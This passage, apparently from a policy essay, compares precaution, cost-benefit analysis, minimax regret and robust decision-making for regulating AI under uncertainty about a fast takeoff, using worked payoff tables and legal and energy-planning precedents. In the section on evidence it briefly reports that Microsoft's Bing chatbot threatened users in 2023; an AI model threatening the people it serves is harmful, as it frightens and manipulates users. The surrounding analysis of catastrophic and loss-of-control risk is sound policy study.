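His example makes precaution look easy because the sacrifice is so small. Suppose option A's good result were a cure for your fatal illness instead of $100. You would then care a great deal about what you gave up by choosing B, and the principle would no longer require that choice. Bostrom sees the choice about superintelligence in much this way. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, but Sunstein objects that banning them could deprive very poor people of cheap food, and says the example now looks badly out of date. People can easily underestimate what they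 give up by taking a precaution when the technology is new and its benefits have yet to arrive.

As with maximin, officials have to decide which threats are realistic. The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree about whether a fast takeoff is. One workable test, borrowed from the Commission, is whether credible experts can describe how the harm would happen. A fast takeoff passes this test, but so does an abuse of centralised control over AI.

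Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which otherwise attacks precautionary thinking. When people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign it a probability, he argues, regulators should leave a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest way to achieve it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use this principle against critics of AI regulation who cite Sunstein. They stress that in such cases he asks only for cost-effective measures, not for a full comparison of costs and benefits.

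In later work, Sunstein also calls for the rough weighing described under maximin, which compares what a precaution gains in the worst case with what it gives up. He says that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and gives AI as one possible example. On this view, there is a good case for Hedge under either set of payoffs, and for Restriction mainly if it would make a fast takeoff much less damaging.

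### The paralysis objection

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong version is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every option carries some threat of harm. Releasing a powerful model might help terrorists, and withholding it might leave hospitals without a defence against hackers. If each option's proponent has to prove that it is safe, nobody can do anything, including regulators who favour precaution, because they can't prove that precaution is safe either.

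Defenders can reply that the burden of proof falls on people who want to do something new, not on those who want to stop them. This answer is clear only because it ignores the harms of stopping. A licensing system for AI is also new, so its critics can ask its designers for proof that no future government will misuse it.

A better reply is to count only severe and plausible harms. Suppose a rule forbids any policy that could score below −300. Under the strong-effect payoffs, Resilience scores −1,000 in a fast takeoff, Hedge scores −500, and Restriction scores −200, so the rule allows only Restriction. But if we add the "abuse" state from the previous section, where Restriction scores −1,000, the rule forbids all three policies again. The threshold prevents paralysis only when at least one policy carries no plausible risk of catastrophe. With AI, people worried about takeoff and people worried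 about tyranny can both point to a plausible catastrophe.

Proportionality works even when every option is dangerous. The Commission's guidelines require officials to compare the overall consequences of acting and not acting, so they can choose the least bad option instead of rejecting them all. The guidelines also direct officials towards less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection. But officials are then weighing one harm against another, which the strong version of the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

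### Is it just cost-benefit analysis?

If precautions must be proportionate, address a plausible harm and have benefits that justify their costs, the precautionary principle begins to resemble cost-benefit analysis. The European Commission says its comparison of costs and benefits is not purely economic, because it includes factors such as public acceptability and gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

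A government that gives extra weight to gains in a fast takeoff is more cautious than one that maximises unweighted expected value, but it uses the same method with different break-even points. Suppose it counts every point a policy gains in a fast takeoff as two. In the worked table, Hedge then overtakes Resilience when the probability of a fast takeoff passes 9.1% instead of 16.7%, and Restriction overtakes Hedge at 72.2% instead of 83.9%.

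In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend precaution. In closely connected systems, damage can spread from one part to the next, so the harm from delay can grow exponentially while the cost of early safeguards grows linearly. If damage doubles every week, a five-week delay makes it 32 times as large, while five weeks of safeguards cost five times as much as one week. The case for acting may even be strongest when officials know least. For example, closing borders can contain a new disease in its first days but achieves little once the disease is everywhere.

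For AI, Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators might tighten safety standards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, rather than wait for the final results. This is sensible if a dangerous ability could spread quickly and the standards are easy to relax later. But the contrast between multiplying and adding doesn't hold for every policy. If AI speeds up research, each month of lost progress also delays whatever would have built on it, so the harm from a broad restriction could compound too. Kolt and colleagues say their argument applies in certain cases, depending largely on how closely AI is connected to other systems.

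The remaining differences from cost-benefit analysis are mostly procedural. Under the precautionary principle, officials can act on a danger they cannot yet quantify, whereas the American agencies that Phillips-Robins studied mostly left such dangers out of their analyses. Officials can also require companies to produce the missing evidence. These differences help when information is poor, but they don't determine how much of AI's benefits a government should give up for safety.

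### A duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They are especially worried about a fast takeoff, which would leave very little time to learn how to control the system, though they accept that diminishing returns might make a fast takeoff impossible.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies to AI. Treaties on climate change, the ozone layer, the oceans and biodiversity have made precaution a general principle of environmental law, they say, and courts and treaties have since extended it to public health. They conclude that it can also cover other technologies that threaten human life. Many experts think AI could cause irreversible harm, and the paper argues that scientific disagreement about this does not excuse inaction. It also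 argues that precaution imposes duties on states as well as permitting them to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which applies when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues also invoke the right to life, partly because human rights courts have jurisdiction to hear complaints. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess certain industrial risks and inform the public about them.

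The early steps have much more support than the later ones. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that found no authoritative international ruling recognising precaution as general or customary law. The organisation's Appellate Body had earlier said that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. No court cited in the article has accepted the analogy needed to extend the principle to extinction from AI.

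Reversing the burden of proof has even weaker legal support. The UN's World Charter for Nature says that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". But in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that reversal lacks sufficient international support, though they favour it for AI. They borrow a practical argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. This is true of AI companies, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment illustrate.

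Even if the duty exists, due diligence would leave governments a lot of choice. A state could assess the danger, share information with other states and adopt moderate safeguards, which is close to Hedge. The law more clearly helps a government that has already decided to restrict AI and faces a complaint under trade rules. In a 2001 asbestos case, the Appellate Body allowed states to base health measures on a minority scientific opinion, provided it came from qualified and respected sources.

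### How much evidence is enough

American opponents of AI regulation often say there is too little evidence to justify it. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies.

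In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a record without accidents is little help in predicting unprecedented ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Some evidence also arrives too late to be useful. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," an ambassador for small island states said of climate change in 1991.

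Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tactics that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose, although a general note about such affiliations was later added. This is a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

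Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one as of February 2025.

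The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard for highly committal policies, and a duty to register a model commits a government to little. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency requirements. Companies may worry that reports will lead to stricter rules later, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Their claim that the costs are negligible is more convincing for registration than for independent risk assessments, which take time and expertise.

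A more serious limit of process rules is that they help a government only if it has time to read the reports, agree on what they mean and respond. If takeoff lasts a few months, officials would need to have decided in advance which findings would trigger which restrictions, based on the evidence they have now.

### Paying for harm instead of preventing it

Some critics reject the whole approach. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, argued for an "innovation principle" over precaution and complained that AI policy was too concerned with hypothetical worst cases. Howell (2024) makes a more developed argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. In Howell's view, risk management depends on regulators knowing roughly what could go wrong. But generative AI keeps adapting, and people use it in social systems that nobody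 fully understands, so rules written in advance cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen.

Howell's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (AEI, 2024) criticizes the EU's AI Act, which it traces to the precautionary principle. The Act sorts applications by expected risk and imposes the strictest requirements on the riskiest. But developers of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it. Howell would prefer separate rules for particular uses, along with insurance and other ways to compensate people harmed by AI. She considers some harm inevitable while society learns about the technology.

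Howell and Kolt et al. both observe that AI and society form a complex system whose behaviour nobody can predict, but one recommends repairing the damage afterwards and the other acting early. The choice depends on whether society could recover. An insurer can pay for a faulty medical diagnosis or a crashed trading system, and developers and customers will learn from the claims which uses are dangerous, but nobody could pay claims after human extinction. Compensation therefore suits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one, unless the fast one began with accidents large enough to alarm people but small enough to survive.

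## Minimax regret: limiting the cost of having chosen wrongly

A government that restricts AI and then sees a slow takeoff has given up large benefits for little in return. One that leaves AI alone and then faces a fast takeoff has missed a chance to reduce the damage. A government using minimax regret compares the sizes of these two mistakes without considering how likely either is.

A policy's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff there and the best payoff any available policy gets there. In the earlier notation, the regret of policy *c* in state *s* is

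max *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*), where the maximum is taken over every available policy *d*.

The rule is to find each policy's largest regret in any state, then pick the policy for which that figure is smallest. Regret here means a calculated difference rather than an emotion. Dominitz and Manski recount that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by Wald, whose maximin rule he thought too pessimistic. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) also credits the economist Jürg Niehans, who wrote about it in 1948.

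In the worked table, the best payoffs are 100 if takeoff is slow and −950 if it is fast, which gives these regrets.

| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Hedge | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Restriction | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Hedge has by far the smallest maximum regret because it comes close to the best policy in both states, though it is the best in neither. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, has long used minimax regret and describes it as choosing "the option that is never very wrong".

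### How it differs from maximin

Maximin picks Restriction from the same table because it depends only on each policy's worst outcome. Minimax regret, as Manski explains, compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same state. Hedge's payoff of −960 is catastrophic, but no other policy would have scored more than 10 points higher in that state.

According to Anderson and Zachary (2022) in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, one of the main attractions of minimax regret is that a scenario that is disastrous whatever the planner does no longer determines the choice on its own.

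Maximin is also sensitive to losses the decision doesn't affect. Suppose officials learn that an unrelated war would lower every policy's payoff by 1,200 points if takeoff is slow. Slow takeoff is now the worse state, so maximin switches from Restriction to Resilience. Minimax regret still picks Hedge because the gaps between the policies stay the same in each state. In Anderson and Zachary's example, a planner using maximin to decide how much electricity generation to build would first have to estimate the cost of hydrogen infrastructure for heating homes.

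They also compared the rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The advantage is modest, and the test gives the scenarios probabilities.

Regret measures both kinds of mistake on the same scale. Manski contrasts this with the statistical tests that medical researchers use to choose treatments. By convention, these tests allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting a better one, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do. A fixed standard of proof for restricting AI would also ignore the size of these harms, whichever side it favoured.

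### When the middle course loses

Under the strong-effect payoffs, the largest regrets are 800 for Resilience, 300 for Hedge and 60 for Restriction, so minimax regret selects Restriction. With the slow payoffs unchanged, Hedge beats Restriction only if Restriction would outperform it by less than 60 points in a fast takeoff. This could happen because no policy changes a fast takeoff much, as in the worked table, or because Hedge already provides nearly all the available protection. Minimax regret therefore does not always select a compromise, and someone who believes that early restrictions would prevent most of the damage will choose Restriction under this rule.

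The result also depends on which states the government includes. If it adds the "abuse" state from the section on maximin to the strong-effect version, Restriction's largest regret rises from 60 to 1,100, because Resilience scores 100 in that state and Restriction scores −1,000. Hedge then becomes the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 300.

Minimax regret favours a compromise more reliably when a decision-maker can divide a population between two options. Manski considers a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better. Under minimax regret, the planner gives each treatment to a share of patients proportional to the regret risked by leaving that treatment out. If a government could divide the economy between Resilience and Restriction, and the payoffs in the worked table scaled with each policy's share, it would put 50/110 of the economy, or about 45%, under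 Restriction. Its largest regret would be about 27 points, compared with 50 for Resilience alone and 60 for Restriction alone. But Manski's calculation assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient. The equivalent assumption may not hold for AI, because restricting 45% of developers might do nothing to stop one of the rest from starting a takeoff.

### A halt that nobody chooses

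Suppose someone proposes a global halt to advanced AI development. The halt would be very costly if takeoff is slow (a payoff of −100) but better than any other policy if takeoff is fast (−850). Adding it to the worked table gives these regrets.

| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Hedge | 8 | 110 | 110 |
| Restriction | 60 | 100 | 100 |
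| Global halt | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The halt ranks last, but adding it to the options changes the choice from Hedge to Restriction. The halt raises the best available payoff in a fast takeoff by 100 points, which adds 100 points to every other policy's regret in that state. Hedge's largest regret rises from 10 to 110. Restriction's rises only from 60 to 100, because its largest regret was previously in the slow state. Economists use the term menu dependence when the choice between two options depends on what else is available.

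Advocates could exploit this by adding options to the menu. Any halt that scores better than −900 in a fast takeoff would switch the choice from Hedge to Restriction, provided it does badly enough in a slow one that the government doesn't pick the halt itself. People who want faster development could propose a crash programme that scores 200 if takeoff is slow and −1,200 if it is fast. If they added it to the original three policies, the largest regrets would be 100 for Resilience, 108 for Hedge, 160 for Restriction and 250 for the crash programme, so Resilience would win. With both the halt and the crash programme on the menu, Hedge wins again, but only because these numbers happen to offset each other. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single best one in some scenario can be made to win by adding one more option with suitably chosen scores.

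Adding an option changes the regrets of the others only if it beats them all in at least one state, and officials can refuse to consider proposals that nobody could carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably rule out a global halt for this reason, since they think that even nonproliferation would need unprecedented international coordination. But a government choosing between Hedge and Restriction would then have to decide whether a halt is feasible, even if it has no intention of joining one.

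Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best, which reduces the influence of a single extreme proposal. On that measure, Hedge ranks first in the worked table whether or not the halt is included. But if advocates submit two slightly different versions of the halt, the medians shift and Restriction ranks first.

### Is menu dependence irrational?

Critics of minimax regret say that a rational chooser's preference between two options should not depend on a third that nobody will take. Hedge scores 52 points higher than Restriction in a slow takeoff and 10 points lower in a fast one, whether or not a halt is also an option.

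A defender can answer that the halt shows more of the damage from a fast takeoff was avoidable than officials had thought. Officials who expect a public inquiry have reason to care about this, because the inquiry will compare what they did with what they could have done. The defence is weaker for a government that cares only about results, because the halt doesn't change what Hedge or Restriction would achieve.

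Anderson and Zachary show that the rule can also produce circular preferences. In a simple case, policies A, B and C have these payoffs in three states.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If only A and B are available, the largest regret is 2 for A and 3 for B, so A is the minimax regret choice. The same calculation favors B over C and C over A. If a government compared the policies two at a time, whoever set the order could steer it to any of the three.

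Considering policies as a package can similarly change which ones a legislature should adopt under minimax regret. Suppose that each of two safeguards lowers the outcome's score by 3 points if takeoff is slow and raises it by 4 if takeoff is fast. A legislature that considers them separately will adopt both, because the maximum regret for each is 3 if adopted and 4 if rejected. If it considers them together, the maximum regret is 8 for adopting neither, 6 for adopting both and 4 for adopting just one. It should then adopt just one, although neither safeguard affects how well the other works. A legislature maximising expected value would make the same choice either way.

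These are real defects, but every rival rule has defects of its own. In 1951 the mathematician John Milnor drew up a list of reasonable requirements for choosing without probabilities and showed that no rule can meet them all. Three of them are enough to show the conflict:

- Adding the same amount to every policy's payoff in one state should not change the choice.
- Adding an option that nobody picks should not change it.
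- Splitting one state into several identical ones should not change it.

Maximin violates the requirement about added amounts, as the example of the unrelated war showed. Minimax regret violates the requirement about added options, and treating all states as equally likely violates the requirement about splitting states.

Someone who insists on all three and has no reason to favour any state over another runs into a contradiction. Compared with Restriction, Hedge gains 52 points in one state and loses 10 in the other, so Hedge should rank higher. But if we split the fast state into six, Hedge gains 52 points in one state and loses 10 in each of six others, 60 in total, so Restriction should rank higher. Weighting the states resolves the contradiction, as it does with Hurwicz's principles, but brings back something like probabilities.

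Later writers looked for conditions that minimax regret does satisfy. The economist Jörg Stoye found eight that together imply it. One allows a new option to change the choice only if it is itself chosen or does better than every existing option in some state. The halt meets this condition because no other option scores as high as −850 in a fast takeoff. Whether the condition is reasonable or merely convenient depends on what the chooser wants from a rule. Minimax regret suits officials who have agreed on the options in advance, but it is risky when interested parties can add more options.

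### "No-regret" policies

Policy writers also use "no-regret", but with a different meaning. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to policies that will help however AI develops. They divide resilience policies into four groups and count three as no-regret. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds technical and institutional capacity, for example through more expertise in government. The third provides direct protection, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers.

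The fourth group contains the measures that might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open model releases and a diverse set of regulators instead of a single one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these measures anyway, so their overall strategy is not "no-regret" as they use the term.

Adopting a no-regret policy is better than not adopting it in every state, so dominance is enough to justify it. Minimax regret is for the remaining choices, where each option does worse than another in some state. Hedge has the smallest maximum regret in the worked table, but it is not a no-regret policy, because Resilience does better if takeoff is slow.

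No-regret measures also do not resolve the main dispute. Suppose an early warning system would add 5 points to every payoff in the worked table. The government should build it, but all the regrets would stay the same, so the system would not help it choose between Resilience, Hedge and Restriction. An early warning system costs money, so it counts as no-regret only if it would repay that cost even when nothing goes wrong.

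### Experience in infrastructure planning

Planners have proposed minimax regret for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. Its use in Britain's electricity system, where it is called "least worst regret", is particularly well documented. Each year the system operator recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure for a coming winter. Too little risks blackouts, and too much wastes money. In 2015 the operator valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and put the cost of each extra megawatt of capacity at £49,000.

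EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, reproduces a simplified version of the calculation from 2016. The regrets are in millions of pounds.

| Scenario | 51 GW | 52.8 GW | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm winter | 0 | 40 | 82 | 167 |
| Base case | 83 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Cold winter | 245 | 22 | 0 | 34 |
| 2.8 GW of capacity fails to appear | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 167 |

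The rule picks 53.8 GW without requiring an estimate of how likely the missing capacity was, but the result depends on which scenarios the operator includes. Without the missing-capacity scenario, the rule would pick 52.8 GW. If the operator had kept that scenario and left out the warm winter, the rule would pick 55.6 GW.

Anderson and Zachary found the same dependence on extremes in the 2015 report. Two of its 19 scenarios determined the recommendation of 47.8 GW. Changing the other 17 would have made no difference unless it made them more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary think that planners who avoid having to choose probabilities largely face the problem of choosing extreme scenarios instead.

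In *CSNP*, a note for the operator, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) call the rule's objectivity "illusory" and warn that interested parties could game it. They suspect that planners might choose the extreme scenarios to get an answer that already seems reasonable. They also reject a version that weights each scenario, because the weights are subjective and are not probabilities. In the capacity calculation, changing the weights has no effect until an extreme scenario's weight is so low that the scenario drops out.

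*CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a companion report for the operator's long-term network plan, compared minimax regret with several alternatives and recommended robust Bayesian analysis. This method assigns probabilities to the scenarios and then varies them to find an option that stays close to the best throughout. Minimax regret ranked second. Palmer and colleagues thought it too cautious for a network that must expand ahead of demand. According to the Energy Networks Association, the operator also had a practical reason to change its method, because it was moving to a single planned pathway for the nearer term, which leaves fewer scenarios to compare.

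These verdicts are not independent, because Zachary co-wrote the 2022 paper and was on the Edinburgh team that worked on both 2025 documents. The case for probabilities is also weaker for AI. Dent and colleagues prefer them because they think the possible futures of the electricity system are well enough understood, and they accept that deep uncertainty may make it necessary to proceed without precise ones. But their warnings about gaming and extreme scenarios apply at least as strongly to AI as to electricity.

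The rule was still used to set capacity targets in 2026. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) explains that the operator now handles more of the uncertainty with statistical simulations, which leaves fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. To keep supplies as secure as in previous years, the operator added 0.4 GW to the target the rule produced for the winter of 2027–28. The panel supported this but called it ad hoc and asked for a more formal approach to risk. In effect, the operator corrected the rule's result to match a level of caution that officials had already chosen.

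In planning Britain's network, NESO applies minimax regret only to projects that should go ahead at the earliest possible date in at least one scenario. An AI regulator could similarly reserve the rule for measures that would have to start now if takeoff were fast, and postpone decisions that can wait in every scenario.

### Few applications to AI policy

Explicit uses of minimax regret in AI policy appear rare. Dominitz and Manski explain the rule in a paper about superintelligence, but they ask whether machines will outperform people at handling missing data, not which policies governments should adopt. The closest precedent may be climate policy. Manski and two colleagues used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming when several climate models disagreed and nobody could show which was best. Governments face a similar disagreement about AI.

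Applying minimax regret seriously to AI would require payoffs that people on both sides could accept. British planners can put a price on a blackout and on a power station. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost by restricting AI.

Rough payoffs may sometimes be enough for officials to choose a policy. In the worked table, minimax regret still selects Hedge if all the gaps between policies in a fast takeoff are nearly six times as large as stated, or only a sixth as large. But the gap between Hedge and Restriction in a fast takeoff is 10 points in the worked table and 300 in the strong-effect version. People who disagree by that factor of 30 will not get the same answer from minimax regret.

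## Robust decision-making: testing policies against many futures

When people disagree this widely about payoffs, analysts can look for the conditions that would make each policy fail before asking which policy is best. Robust decision-making (RDM) is a procedure for doing this. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed it for long-term problems such as climate change and water supply.

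RDM originated in an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how anyone could use insights from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Lempert answers that people can still use such a model to find which choices go badly under which assumptions.

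An official who maximises expected value has to settle the probabilities before comparing policies. Analysts using RDM instead start with the policies people already favour and look for assumptions that would make them fail. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions made under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. They also let opponents attack a policy by attacking the forecast behind it, even if the policy would be sensible without the forecast.

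### How the procedure works

Analysts begin by framing the choice with the people who have to make it. Together they list the goals, the available actions, the uncertainties no one controls, and the relationships that connect actions to results. They usually put those relationships into a computer model.

The computer then **runs each policy through many futures**, where a future is one set of values for all the uncertain inputs. In an early application, Lempert and David Robalino asked whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly companies learn from one another about new equipment. They selected 1,611 futures that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. In each future they tested a tax, a subsidy,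 both together and neither.

Next, the analysts **find the conditions under which each policy fails**. A search algorithm looks for a short description that covers many of the failures and few of the successes, such as "climate damage is high and new technology spreads slowly". Lempert and Robalino used simpler statistics because these algorithms were not yet ready. They found that the tax alone did best when climate damage was small and few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology, and that the combination did best otherwise.

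The analysts then **compare the trade-offs**, and can use probabilities again at this point. Lempert and Robalino drew a chart with the probability of serious climate damage on one axis and the probability of serious obstacles on the other, and marked which policy was better at each point. Readers could then find the better policy given their own beliefs. The combination was better over more of the chart than the tax alone, partly because it was only slightly worse where the tax was better.

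Finally, they **revise the policies** and test them again. A revised policy is often adaptive, with actions to take now, signposts to watch for, and further actions to take if one appears. In the carbon study, the subsidy would end once the new technology won enough of the market or clearly failed to. Lempert and Robalino also had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for a future that would overturn their conclusion, and it found none.

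RDM has no decision rule of its own. Analysts can count the futures in which a policy meets a target, compare policies by their largest regret, or accept any policy whose regret stays below a limit. These criteria sometimes rank policies differently, so choosing among them is part of framing the problem.

Analysts can also use probabilities for some uncertainties and not for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 structurally different versions of a model of the economy and climate. For each version, the study averages over uncertain parameters to find the policy with the highest expected value. It then picks the one of these 100 policies with the smallest maximum regret across all the versions. A similar study of AI could include both camps' models of how AI affects society without anyone having to say which is more likely.

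### Stress-testing the worked table

Suppose a government doesn't know whether takeoff will be fast or slow, or how much its policies could achieve in a fast one. It can test its three policies against a slow takeoff, a fast takeoff with the payoffs from the worked table, and a fast takeoff with the strong-effect payoffs. The regrets are below.

| Policy | Slow | Fast, weak effect | Fast, strong effect |
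|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 0 | 50 | 800 |
| Hedge | 8 | 10 | 300 |
| Restriction | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Officials decide that regret may not exceed 10 points. Hedge is the only policy that stays within this limit in both of the first two futures. In the third, it exceeds the limit by 290 points, so no policy meets the limit in every future.

The real payoffs could lie between the two versions. If all the fast payoffs move a tenth of the way from the worked table to the strong-effect version, Hedge's regret in a fast takeoff rises from 10 to 39. Hedge therefore passes only if Restriction would do barely better than Hedge in a fast takeoff. The government now knows to investigate whether it could enforce restrictions on developers abroad, and whether those restrictions would delay a takeoff long enough to make it safer. A better forecast of when takeoff will begin would not answer either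 question.

Officials can also calculate how confident they would have to be to abandon Hedge. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 25%, Restriction has a higher expected value than Hedge when the chance of a strong effect, given a fast takeoff, is above about 50%. With a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, the threshold is about 14%. With a 10% chance, Hedge has the higher expected value even if a strong effect is certain.

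The next step is to revise Hedge. Suppose the government prepares restrictions in advance but imposes them only if agreed warning signs appear. Monitoring and false alarms lower the slow payoff from 92 to 90. The fast payoffs become −958 with a weak effect and −240 with a strong one, a little worse than Restriction's because the restrictions start later. The regrets in the three futures are now 10, 8 and 40. The revised policy still fails in the third future, but by 30 points instead of 290.

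These numbers depend on the warning signs appearing in time and the government acting on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests some possible triggers, including AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans based on slow progress. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed and checked the work.

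Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research shows how hard the second trigger would be to apply. Officials would have to decide beforehand whether "leads" means the same as "substantially automates", and whether to trust a company's measurement of itself. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

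### Looser meanings of "robust"

Many writers on AI policy recommend robust policies without running this kind of test. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be helpful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions proved wrong. This is sensible, since they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. But a policy that is harmless in a fast takeoff can still be useless in one. They also recommend open model releases, even though these may do harm if their assumptions are wrong.

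RAND itself publishes work that uses the idea loosely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) Their strategy involves neither winning the race to AGI nor slowing it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to make polarised debates more productive by identifying two things humanity needs to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough to make that possible. Both sides of a debate could accept these aims and still disagree about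 licences for AI developers. To use RDM, somebody would have to turn the aims into specific policies and estimate how each would perform in each future.

Governments and researchers also use scenarios without a computer model. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, presents five scenarios that combine six major uncertainties in different ways. GO-Science deliberately left out any action by the British government, so that officials could add a policy and consider what it would change. This avoids the problem with forecasts that already include a guess about policy.

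RAND has also run exercises in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders respond to an imaginary AGI crisis. Girven reports 52 sessions, each based on one of nine crises, and more than 1,400 hours of play. Participants may hesitate or misunderstand one another in ways that a model would not capture. But 52 sessions can cover only a tiny fraction of the futures a computer could test, and a different group might have made different choices.

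### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has tested specific AI policies against five scenarios, including a takeoff. CFG's *AI Preparedness* starts with more than forty options for Europe and keeps twenty that its staff judged valuable across the scenarios.

In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for supremacy. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own research and improvement compounds.

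Seven staff members independently assessed each option. They scored its urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or could backfire. They also said how confident they were in recommending it, and each picked ten favourites. CFG kept options that did well across the scenarios and gave extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. If three or more raters saw serious drawbacks in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial but did not automatically reject it.

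The surviving options include a unified European capital market, government hiring of AI experts at close to industry pay, AI-powered cyber defence and research on AI safety. CFG thinks the capital market would matter most in Big AI and Arms Race, where access to money decides who can compete, but would also help Europe mobilise quickly in Takeoff. An alliance with countries such as Britain, Japan and India would be essential in Arms Race but only moderately valuable in Takeoff, where events could move faster than diplomacy.

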